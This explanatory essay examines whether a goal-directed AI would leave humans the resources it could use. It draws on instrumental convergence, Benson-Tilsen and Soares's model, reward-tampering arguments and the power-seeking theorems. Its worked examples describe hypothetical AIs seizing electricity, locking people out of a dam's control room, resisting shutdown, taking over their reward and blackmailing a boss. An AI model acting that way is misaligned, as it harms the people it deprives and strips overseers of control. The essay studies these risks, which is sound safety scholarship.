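# Whether a goal-directed AI would let humans share the resources it needs

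## What does it mean for an AI to tolerate humans sharing resources?

An artificial intelligence (AI) runs on electricity, computer chips, land and raw materials, and people depend on many of the same resources. Since the 2000s, researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI have argued about what a very capable system would do with the resources people use. Those who expect it to take them usually argue that humans hold things the AI could use and may interfere with its plans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both reasons in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), writing that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

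An AI tolerates humans sharing resources when it could take the resources they hold and would have a use for them, but leaves them with humans anyway. A system that is too weak to take the resources, or has no use for them, is not showing tolerance.

### The basic terms

An AI is goal-directed if we can accurately describe its behaviour as choosing actions by how far they advance some objective. A navigation app is a simple example, since it compares routes and picks the one with the earliest arrival. The definition doesn't require feelings or malice. According to Clark (2026) in *The Veto Variable*, the behaviour only has to come close to maximising some objective, whether a programmer wrote it or it emerged in training.

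A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because that helps with a final goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals, such as getting resources. The *If Anyone Builds It* page *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of drivers who are heading to different places but almost all have to stop for fuel at some point. The thesis does not require agents to want resources for their own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, illustrates this with plane passengers, who all bought tickets without needing to love buying them. The word "helps" is somewhat vague, though. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental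 Convergence* that Bostrom's version of the argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, for instance whether that means making its achievement more probable.

Expected value is the average result of an option, with each possible result weighted by its probability. If a commute by motorway takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes on the fifth, its expected time is 36 minutes. The motorway is therefore faster on average than a back road that always takes 40 minutes, even though it is sometimes much slower.

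A resource is rival if one party's use of it makes it unavailable to another. A parking space is rival, unlike a recipe, which two cooks can follow on the same evening. Electricity, land and chips are rival, so if an AI and a town want the same ones, they cannot both have them.

An AI is indifferent to humans if its final goal gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to them. It could still harm them, just as a contractor with nothing against moss destroys it when paving a yard. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) defines indifference precisely by dividing the world into regions and giving the agent a utility function, which assigns a number to each state a region could be in. The agent is indifferent to a region if that number is the same for every state. Anything it does there is for the sake of what it can then achieve elsewhere.

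A satiable goal, such as filling a bath, can be fully met with a limited amount of resources. More resources always help with an insatiable goal, such as earning as much money as possible. A goal that sounds satiable can turn out to be insatiable when the AI is maximising its chance of success. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to check that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the AI and it has nothing better to do, it keeps checking. Arbital gives the example of an AI that wants a button to stay pressed and uses another star's worth of energy to raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999. Arbital allows an exception for an agent whose task needs only bounded space, time and effort, and whose goal includes a penalty for affecting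 the rest of the world. Engineers would have to build such an agent on purpose.

### Where the question comes from

The oldest example in circulation is usually attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. An AI sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture in mathematics, and consumes the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. The goal doesn't mention people, so it gives the AI no reason to spare the land they live on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take the attribution from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky.

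The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalized the same thought in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." In a talk that year, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It resists anyone who tries to unplug it, because it couldn't play chess unplugged. It also copies itself onto other machines and acquires space, time, energy and matter, with no built-in reason to care whom it hurts.

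Bostrom gave the thesis its present name in 2012. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. People have good instrumental reasons to fill out their tax returns, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. He limited his strongest conclusion, that a very wide range of final goals would lead to unlimited resource acquisition, to a superintelligence with no serious rival. For agents that face others of similar power, he thought strategic considerations might qualify the conclusion in ways that nobody yet fully understood. The Riemann example returned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the AI turns the Earth into "computronium", a hypothetical programmable matter, and resists any attempt to switch it off.

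Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals, and Frank Tipler argued in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite both objections, and they built their formal model of resource-gathering agents partly to answer such claims.

### What an AI could do instead of sharing

In the extreme case, an AI that does not tolerate humans sharing resources would consume the Earth. "Not tolerating" can also mean several less extreme things, which call for different arguments.

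| What the AI does | What humans lose | What an argument for it has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outbids humans | Resources they can no longer afford | The AI can pay, and gains more from the resource than people can offer for it |
| Confines humans to less | Part of their share, without their consent | Taking pays better than buying or leaving alone |
| Manages humans without a say | Control over decisions, and perhaps nothing material | Human decisions threaten the goal, and the AI can neutralise them at an acceptable price |
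| Kills humans | Everything | Living humans cost the AI more than killing them would, even after it has confined or managed them |

People an AI manages might be far better supplied than people it has merely outbid, so the rows are not simply degrees of one harm. Writers on the subject often group these outcomes together. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro expects AI systems to take what others have "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder." His premise is that most goals go better with more resources. That would give an AI a reason to want a farmer's field, for example, but it doesn't settle whether the AI would buy the field or murder the farmer to get it.

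Clark emphasizes the difference between managing humans and killing them. Suppose an AI's final goal is human welfare, correctly specified. Such an AI cannot kill everyone, because that would destroy what it is trying to promote. But without hurting anyone, it could still ensure that humans are never in a position to use their power to switch it off, even if they formally keep that power. On his account, whether an AI removes humans, obeys them, makes itself indispensable or influences them depends on which option has the smallest downside for it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also cites loss of control as a reason to regard an AI takeover as a moral catastrophe. Humanity could lose control of its own future and every human could be disenfranchised, which is a different claim from extinction.

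The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), finds a similar slide in the way people state instrumental convergence. Showing that something would be useful for many goals doesn't show that many agents will pursue it, or that they will pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that he would find money useful but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The comparison is fair within limits, but an indifferent AI by definition has none of those values. The example leaves open whether anyone will build such an AI, and whether something other than values would hold it back.

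### Five terms

Whether an AI does better by leaving humans their share comes down to a comparison. Leaving it is at least as good for the AI when

contribution + concern + cost of taking ≥ value of the resources + expected interference.

All five are expected values in one unit, namely how far the AI gets with its goal.

Contribution is anything humans supply to the AI, such as repairs, chips, knowledge or traded goods, that they would stop supplying if it took their share of the resources. Concern is the weight the AI's final goal gives to how humans fare, and it is zero for an indifferent AI.

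Seizing resources takes effort, causes delay and damage, and may provoke resistance, so even the stronger side can lose a lot by it. A talk summary on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), describes parties that make themselves so complicated that competitors waste resources just trying to sense and represent them. In that scenario, everyone has a reason to seek peaceful coexistence, and some weaker parties can survive alongside stronger ones.

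On the other side, the value of the resources is how much more of its goal the AI can achieve with them than without them. Expected interference is the loss the AI expects from what people might do if it leaves them alone, such as switching it off, changing its goal or building a rival. On the *If Anyone Builds It* page, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions, which would lower expected interference.

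Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a narrower version of the same comparison. Their agents trade and cooperate only while doing so gains them more than taking the resources by force or other means. Humans' bargaining power also depends on what they contribute and what an AI would lose by taking the resources.

Take an indifferent AI whose only final goal is to compute digits of pi, and let it share a hydroelectric dam with a town. One unit is a trillion digits. The townspeople repair the turbines, which is worth 30 units to the AI. Seizing the town's electricity would cost it 35 units and bring in 50. There is also a one in ten chance that the town, if left alone, will shut the AI down at a loss of 100 units, so the expected interference is 10. Then the AI acquires robots that can do a third of the repairs, and nothing else changes. (The figures are invented; nobody has measured the real ones.)

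| Term | Townspeople do all the repairs | Robots do a third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution | 30 | 20 |
| Concern | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of taking | 35 | 35 |
| **Total for leaving** | **65** | **55** |
| Value of the electricity | 50 | 50 |
| Expected interference | 10 | 10 |
| **Total for taking** | **60** | **60** |

At first the AI does better by leaving the town its electricity. Once the robots arrive, the AI does better by taking the electricity, although its goal has not changed and it dislikes the town no more than before. Bostrom warned in 2012 against relying on instrumental reasons for good behaviour, because an AI that cooperates only as a means to its goal will stop when the situation changes. Slight concern for the town would be enough to prevent that here. If the AI's goal gave the town's electricity supply a weight of 5 units, leaving the electricity and taking it would again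 be equally good, at 60.

Each action the AI might take needs its own comparison. In the first column, where the electricity is safe, suppose that for 4 units the AI can lock the townspeople out of the dam's control room while they go on repairing turbines and using power. This saves it 10 units of expected interference, a net gain of 6, so it lets the town keep using electricity but removes its control over the dam.

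### Two disputed assumptions

The account assumes that the AI can take the resources. Thorstad notes that one can question whether anyone will build a system capable of disempowering humanity by 2070, the date philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses in a leading version of the argument. This doubt applies most to the worst outcomes, because an AI needs much less strength to outbid a town for electricity than to rule it. If the AI could take the resources only with great difficulty, the comparison can count that difficulty as a strong reason against taking them.

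The other assumption is that the AI weighs options by their consequences. Omohundro defended it in his 2008 talk with the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, wasting fuel, and other people can exploit the flaw. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would therefore have an incentive to remove all such flaws from itself, and would end up maximising expected utility, meaning expected value as measured by its own goal. Bostrom was less convinced by arguments of this type, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it loses little by leaving some incoherent beliefs in place, and saves the effort of fixing them.

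According to Clark, the assumption requires that the AI can rank any two outcomes. Its rankings must not be circular or jump abruptly, and mixing the same extra possibility into two gambles must not change which one it prefers. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has proposed building AIs that don't meet the first requirement, to keep them from resisting shutdown. Clark accepts that his argument doesn't apply to such AIs.

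Advanced AI might not be an agent at all. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) describe the engineer Eric Drexler's view that a growing collection of AI tools, each doing part of the work of AI research, could become superhumanly intelligent without any component that plans to achieve a goal. But they also cite Bostrom and the essayist Gwern, who worry that people will have strong incentives to give such tools more general abilities, since a more general system can take over more tasks.

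An AI that does not weigh consequences could leave humans more or fewer resources than the five-term comparison predicts. One that followed a firm rule against theft would leave the town its electricity even when taking it would better serve its goals. Arbital describes how a system might come to gather resources without such reasoning. Programmers give it more computing power, its results improve, and training reinforces whatever behaviour came before the improvement. Such a system might go on seizing electricity after it was no longer worth the effort.

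## Why would an AI want resources that humans use?

The usual argument runs as follows.

1. Energy, matter and computing power help with most goals.
2. Humans occupy or use some of the energy, matter and computers within the AI's reach.
3. An indifferent AI has no reason of its own to exempt the human share, so it takes that share whenever taking it helps on balance.

The AI in this argument wants resources because it needs them to do its job, not because it is hostile or wants power. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people who fear AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. (*Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, reproduces the passage.) A desire to rule would be one reason, but the argument above relies on a different one, which is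 that the masters control resources the robots need, such as copper.

Bostrom (2012) makes the fullest case that resources help with most goals. He argues that an AI with mature technology could turn matter and free energy into almost anything. More computers would let it think faster or for longer, and spare material could go into backups and defences. Even an AI that cared only about events on one planet could use resources from elsewhere to plan better for that planet and defend it. He also expects resources to become much easier to get, because a single self-copying space probe could start a colonisation that needs no further resources from the AI.

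The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the claim. He used decision theory to examine an agent with randomly selected desires, and concluded that we should not think it more likely than not that the agent will make choices that help it acquire resources. One reader of his draft objected that none of his models includes the kind of action in dispute, such as gathering supplies for later use. If the reader is right, we can learn little from the result about an agent that can take such actions.

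An AI with no reason to spare a resource would still need a reason to take it. A hiker has no reason to spare any particular pebble, but leaves nearly all of them on the path because they aren't worth the effort of picking up.

### Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into n regions. At every time step, the agent picks one action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its current state. The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has put there. An action may use up those resources, return them, or return more. The returned resources and those the agent didn't allocate form the pool for the next step. Resources can include steel, a technology, or the means of travelling to a distant region.

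The agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ is the value the agent puts on it. The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total value. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in region h, where humans live, then U_h is a constant and the region matters to the agent only for the resources it adds to the pool.

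The theorems need one more definition. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a single region in which every action returns at least the resources that went into it, and some action yields new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare it to making solar panels, which costs energy at first and later pays it back. (The comparison is a little loose, since in the formal definition no single step may run at a loss.)

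Now let u be the best total the agent can reach outside h without any resources from h. The main theorem has three conditions:

- There is a cheap lunch in h, and any resources it needs to get going are ones that the agent's plan for the other regions leaves idle.
- The cheap lunch supplies the resources that this plan for the other regions needs, when it needs them.
- The plan for the other regions scores higher than u.

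If all three conditions hold and the agent is indifferent to h, then every optimal strategy includes at least one action in h that yields new resources. This is because a strategy that draws no resources from h scores at most u plus the constant U_h, while combining the cheap lunch with the plan that uses its resources scores more.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a version of this result for an agent that does care about h. Let Δ be the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and worst states h could be in. The conclusion still follows if the plan for the other regions is worth more than u + Δ. The agent's concern for humans can therefore protect them only if the agent would gain no more than Δ by taking their resources.

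The theorem rules out an AI that gets nothing from the human region, h, but it doesn't show that the AI would strip the region of its resources. Buying a tonne of copper from the people in h counts as "an action that yields new resources", so an AI that only ever bought things there would satisfy the theorem.

The stripping comes from an example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which means the cell has been burnt. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may weight some regions more heavily than others.

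If the human region has a weight of zero and the other regions start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all the human cells, or all but one. Burning a human cell provides the resources to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1.

An agent can value what happens in a region and still harm its inhabitants. Suppose they live in the row 010010 and like it that way, while the agent values 1s in that row and gains nothing by moving energy between regions. The agent burns two of the zeros and uses the energy to flip the other two, leaving four 1s and two burnt cells. This gives the agent more of what it values but destroys the arrangement the inhabitants liked.

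The requirement of m zeros elsewhere guarantees that the agent has a use for the energy in every human cell, which is why the human region loses everything in this example. If there were six human cells and only two zeros elsewhere, an indifferent agent would burn two cells and gain nothing from burning the other four, though it would have no reason to spare them either.

### Their two conclusions

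Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent will not "leave humans alone" unless its utility function gives weight to the state of the region humans occupy, and perhaps not even then. They say that anyone who disagrees has to argue that the region's resources are not worth what it would take to get them, which they find implausible. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds roughly another 100 million joules of chemical energy.

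One objection to Tipler's argument that resources are too abundant to fight over is that an agent can take resources from more than one place. The asteroid belt may well offer more energy that is easier to collect, but an agent that puts solar panels there can also strip the Earth, and will do so if it gains more resources from the Earth than it uses to extract them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also conclude from their model that an agent will trade with people only while trade gains it more than taking would. They think it reasonable to assume that trade is the easiest way to get resources from people, but only while the agent is not much more powerful than all of humanity combined. Past that point, they expect it to choose whatever yields the most. Their example is an agent that spreads robotic laboratories across the biosphere in a way that people cannot prevent, with little regard for whether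 the biosphere stays livable.

In the model, using the Earth as well as the asteroids is easier than it would be in practice. The agent acts in every region at every time step, so working on the Earth never distracts it from the asteroids. It scores only the final state, so it loses nothing by delay. Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, so the people in region h cannot sabotage a mine somewhere else in revenge. They also can't switch the agent off, so the model leaves out one of the main reasons an AI might have for moving against them and covers only the argument from resources.

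Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems must rely on approximations, and that their model doesn't identify when a limited system would start to behave this way. They infer only that a system approximating a maximiser would probably strip a region of resources if it could figure out how. A commenter on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an informal online summary, objected to its claim that the paper had proven instrumental convergence, which the commenter didn't think could be proven. Instead, the commenter said, one can build toy models in which it happens, then ask how much the result depends on the details of the model and how closely the model resembles the world. The commenter expected instrumental convergence to happen in a wide class of toy models and to matter in reality.

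### When the cost of taking is high enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* states that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the resources are useful enough to outweigh the effort of extracting them.

Suppose the region where humans live holds 5 units of energy and the AI would use 2 units to take them. It would gain 3 units, so it would take the energy. If human defences raised the energy needed to 6 units, the AI would lose 1 unit by taking it, so it would leave the region alone even though it was still indifferent to humans. Without those defences, it would leave the region alone only if its concern for humans outweighed the 3-unit gain.

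If seizing a region takes 6 units of resources and yields only 5, the region as a whole is protected, but not necessarily every part of it. If 2 of the 5 units sit in an unguarded reservoir that the AI can drain using half a unit, it gains 1.5 by draining the reservoir and leaving the rest. The protection may also be temporary, since better robots might bring the 6 units down to 4, and then the AI takes everything.

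The example treats all energy as alike, but real resources differ. An AI with a mountain of gravel and no copper would give up six tonnes of gravel for five of copper. What people would need to keep, and how much an AI would lose by letting them keep it, are separate questions.

### Goals that need only a little

The AI in the Bit Universe strips the human region because it always has a use for more energy, so an AI with a modest goal looks much safer. If its only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips, it needs some steel and a machine, and it has no obvious use for the rest of the world.

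Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* that such an AI could never be certain it had finished. It might have hallucinated the paperclips, or have false memories of making them. So, like the AI with the 32 paperclips, it would keep using resources to check. He calls this "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for a goal that seemed to need hardly any.

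*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that the way developers train AI could also lead it to want resources. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward and learns to act so as to get more of it. Imagine a system that runs a greenhouse, with an operator who types in a score every evening. The operator means the score to stand for healthy plants, but everything the system has observed would look the same whether the reward came from healthy plants or from the number in the terminal. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the second explanation, so an idealised agent can never rule it out and has an incentive to take control of the terminal.

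An AI that has taken control of its reward has to keep that control. In an article for The Decoder, a technology news site, Cohen and Hutter argued that more energy can always lower the risk of losing the reward a little further, so a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with humans for all the energy there is. They concluded that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

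Both arguments depend on the last bit of safety outweighing what the AI gives up to get it. Suppose the paperclip AI starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having miscounted, and each unit of energy it uses for checking makes the remaining chance ten times smaller. The first unit raises its probability of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009 and the third by 0.000009. If taking each unit from humans also lowers that probability by 0.0001, perhaps because people might retaliate, the AI takes one unit and stops. In general, an AI with a one in a million chance of having failed can raise its probability of success by at most one in a million, even with all the resources in the universe.

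This is a good answer to Bostrom for many goals, but it works only if the downside falls on an AI that has actually succeeded. We can compare two versions of the goal in a case where seizing the Earth's resources would let the AI correct any miscount, but with a 1 in 1,000 chance that people defeat it first and smash its paperclips.

| The goal | Chance of success if it stops | Chance of success if it seizes everything to recheck |
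| --- | --- | --- |
| A million paperclips exist at the end of the year | 0.999999 | about 0.999 |
| At some point, a million paperclips have existed | 0.999999 | about 0.999999999 |

With the goal in the top row, the AI almost certainly has something to lose, so it stops. With the goal in the bottom row, nobody can undo a success, so the AI has something to lose only if it has miscounted, in which case it needs to act anyway. Even very bad odds in a fight would not deter it. A small change in wording reverses the result, which is a problem for anyone hoping to write a safe goal by hand.

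Penalizing the AI for the resources it uses would stop both versions. If the goal subtracts a little for every joule spent, the penalty applies whether or not the AI has already succeeded, and at some point another check stops being worthwhile. Bostrom's paperclip example allows for this, because it applies only if acquiring more has no relevant downside for the agent. The disagreement is about how often that condition would hold. Early on, when people could still fight back effectively, it would rarely hold for any goal whose achievement they could undo, but it would hold more often as the AI got stronger.

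Another proposal draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that agents could "satisfice", meaning accept any plan that is good enough. An AI satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success would stop checking once it reached that level. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not sure this would be safe, because building a second, powerful AI that maximises the chance of success would also be good enough. A satisficing AI has less reason to take more resources, but it could still accept a plan that takes a great deal.

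The reward-seeking agent is harder to satisfy than the paperclip maker because its task is never finished. If it expects one unit of reward a day for a million days, reducing the risk of losing them all by one in a million is worth a day's reward. So the AI might give up a good deal for even a tiny reduction in that risk.

### Deadlines, discounting and narrow tasks

An agent has less reason to fight humans over a small risk if it discounts, meaning that it gives less weight to rewards the longer it has to wait for them. Suppose each day's delay makes a reward worth 1 per cent less. An endless series of daily rewards is then worth only 100 times one day's reward, so reducing the risk of losing that series by one in a million gains the agent a ten-thousandth of a day's reward. Almost any loss from fighting humans would be larger than that gain.

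Discounting the future would not permanently stop an AI from expanding, however. Bostrom considered an agent that discounts the future and can expand no faster than light. The agent discounts the resources needed to launch a probe in a hundred million years just as heavily as it discounts what the probe will bring back, so the launch remains worthwhile. Discounting does discourage large sacrifices now for a benefit much later. But it doesn't protect humans from a seizure that benefits the AI within days, and an impatient AI would also give less weight to retaliation next year.

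Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources first would be irrational because it would delay the delivery. After delivering the milk, though, the AI could still doubt that it had succeeded and seek resources to check. A deadline removes the incentive to acquire resources afterward more reliably. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, the AI has either succeeded or failed once that time is up, and more resources can't change the result. But during those ten minutes, the goal gives it no reason to respect other people's use of the road.

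A recurring goal, such as making a million paperclips every year, can also discourage an AI from seizing resources that humans use, even though the goal never ends. A war with humans might disrupt next year's production, and that risk is much greater than the risk that this year's count is still wrong after several thousand recounts. The AI would need to be very sure of winning before it risked its factory in a war.

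*Superintelligence 12* also lists short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil as ways to make long investments less attractive to an AI than pursuing its goal directly. One commenter there proposed a simpler fix, telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter argued that an AI able to understand the first half of that instruction should also understand the second. But an AI could understand an instruction without having it as a goal. "Disturbing the world" is also much harder to define than "ten paperclips", because any factory uses steel and warms the air a little, so somebody has to decide how much disturbance is acceptable.

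Training might also produce goals confined to a task without anyone writing them down. Suppose developers reward a system for solving mathematics problems, and it never has an opportunity to seize computers during training. It could have learned to solve problems by any available means, or to solve them by thinking about them. Both goals would have produced the same behaviour so far. The first would give Minsky's Riemann hypothesis machine a reason to take the Earth's resources, while the second would not, because seizing more computers isn't part of what it is trying to do. Developers couldn't tell from the training record alone which goal the system had learned.

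In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) tried to design an agent with a confined goal. They review arguments that an ideal reward-seeker would pursue arbitrary power, including power over people, and describe an agent that learns to collect reward at least as well as a human mentor while consulting the mentor less and less. Under a formal assumption, which they also examine empirically, the agent eventually learns, correctly, that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward, so it has no incentive to shape that world. This result counts against any claim that all capable agents must want more resources, but the agent is still theoretical, and someone would have to choose to build it.

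Cohen, Hutter and Osborne are less hopeful about several other ways to stop an agent from taking over its own reward, and have concerns about all of them. These include short-sighted agents, agents that avoid risk, agents that imitate humans, and quantilization, in which the AI picks at random from the better options instead of always choosing the best.

### Many values instead of one goal

The discussion so far has been about an AI with a single goal, however modest. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that no real intelligence has only one goal, and rejects instrumental convergence outright.

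Part of Heylighen's case resembles Pinker's. He argues that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, which made animals compete for resources. Developers and users select AI for being useful, so he sees nothing in its history that would give it such an urge. This doesn't answer the argument about resources, because an AI doesn't need such an urge to take copper for a job it is trying to finish.

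His other argument is a more serious objection. Heylighen writes that living things choose actions using many "vicarious selectors", the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can do harm. They don't calculate one overall score for each option. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Pain, fear, curiosity and social norms respond to different parts of a situation and often conflict, so when one pushes towards something extreme, the others hold it back. For instance, a hungry person may eat freely until they remember that they want to lose weight.

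He thinks an AI would need something similar to function, because of what AI researchers call the frame problem. Nobody can examine every consequence of every possible action. A chess game with about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has far more possibilities. An AI trying to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to deal with hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. It would also have to track how its solutions interact, since replacing wood with metal stops termites but introduces rust. Values make thinking manageable by limiting it to what is relevant. A system that ignored all values except one would be overwhelmed by possibilities long before it could threaten anyone.

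A defender of the resource argument can accept nearly all of this about exact calculation. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use chess to make the opposite point, that we can confidently predict a much stronger player will win even though we can't predict their moves. An AI can find that spare energy tends to be useful without listing every obstacle, just as people save money without knowing what they will spend it on. Heylighen replies that useful rules of thumb mostly belong to particular kinds of problem and don't carry over well to others, though saving seems to carry over fairly well.

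An AI could have many values and still be indifferent to humans. It might care about paperclips, symmetry, prime numbers and many other things, none of which involves people. It would probably stop recounting its paperclips sooner than an AI that cared only about paperclips, but it would then spend the energy on its other values. More values can easily mean more uses for the same resources, and they protect humans only if at least one of them gives humans some weight. The utility function in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is a sum of separate concerns, one for each region, and the region where humans live is still not safe from the AI.

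Heylighen thinks that current AI takes humans into account to some extent. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and he argues that they pick up its values along with its facts. He also argues that each step in their answers has to be plausible in context as well as useful for reaching the final goal. He puts the probability at zero that such a model, asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, would propose using human flesh as raw material.

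If Heylighen is right, the model isn't an indifferent AI, and which values it has matters more than how many. That would be a strong reason to expect some sharing from systems of this kind. But his own examples suggest that zero is too confident an estimate. He describes a model that tries to save its user's job by finding incriminating information about the boss and using it for blackmail, and he recommends guardrails to prevent this. The information is a resource that someone else controls, and the model would take it because it helps with the task. He also warns that forcing a model to maximise one measure, whatever its other values, would encourage it to look for loopholes and invite the nightmare scenarios he otherwise considers unrealistic.

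## Do the power-seeking theorems show that an AI would take them?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent takes people's resources because it can use the resources and doesn't care about the people. Other researchers have tried to prove more generally that most goals would lead an agent to seek power. Their power-seeking theorems show that, under certain conditions, most goals favour keeping options open, and in particular avoiding shutdown. But the models contain nobody else with goals, so the theorems don't show that an AI would take resources from anyone.

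### Power as the ability to reach many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, which describe a world as a finite list of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. The agent's goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward.

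An agent's power in a state is how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible goals. Someone with money can pursue most projects more easily than someone without it, and someone tied to a chair can pursue hardly any. In symbols, the power of state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a randomly chosen reward function, V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent for R collects from s onward, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit when the agent is very patient.

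Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such numbers.

### One ending against two

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the basic argument with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. His goal can be any ranking of these three endings, including one that puts death first, rather than the game's usual score. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the endings in six ways.

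| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six goals favour going right. If each ending instead gets an independent random value from the same range, each is equally likely to be the best, so two thirds of goals still favour the right branch, which has two of the three endings. If that branch had a thousand endings, 1,000 out of every 1,001 goals would favour it.

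Turner and colleagues' general theorem requires the larger branch to contain a copy of the smaller one, but it doesn't require the values to be independent. This symmetry means we can swap states in pairs so that everything the agent could do on the smaller branch becomes something it could do on the larger one. In Pac-Man, we swap the ghost and the cherry. Each branch's states must also be reachable only through that branch. Any goal that favours the smaller branch can then be paired with one that favours the larger branch, by exchanging the swapped states' rewards. So among all the ways of shuffling a goal's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger branch as the smaller.

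"Most goals" means most of the shuffled goals on that list, each counted equally. It isn't an estimate of which goals developers will give an AI. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some of the shuffled goals than others.

Few environments contain exact copies of this kind. For an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, Turner and colleagues prove a version of the result with conditions that are easier to meet, because it compares only the states, or loops of states, in which the agent could end up. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out. If the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, it does better under most goals by avoiding shutdown.

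Even so, most goals can favour the less powerful option. Turner and colleagues describe a junction where going north leads to three final states and has a power of 3/4, while going northeast leads to only two of them and has a power of 2/3. Two thirds of goals favour northeast because it reaches those two states more directly.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a property they call retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its goal, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose we can change each setting that sends Pac-Man to the ghost into n settings that send him to the fruit, without producing the same setting twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the fruit as to the ghost.

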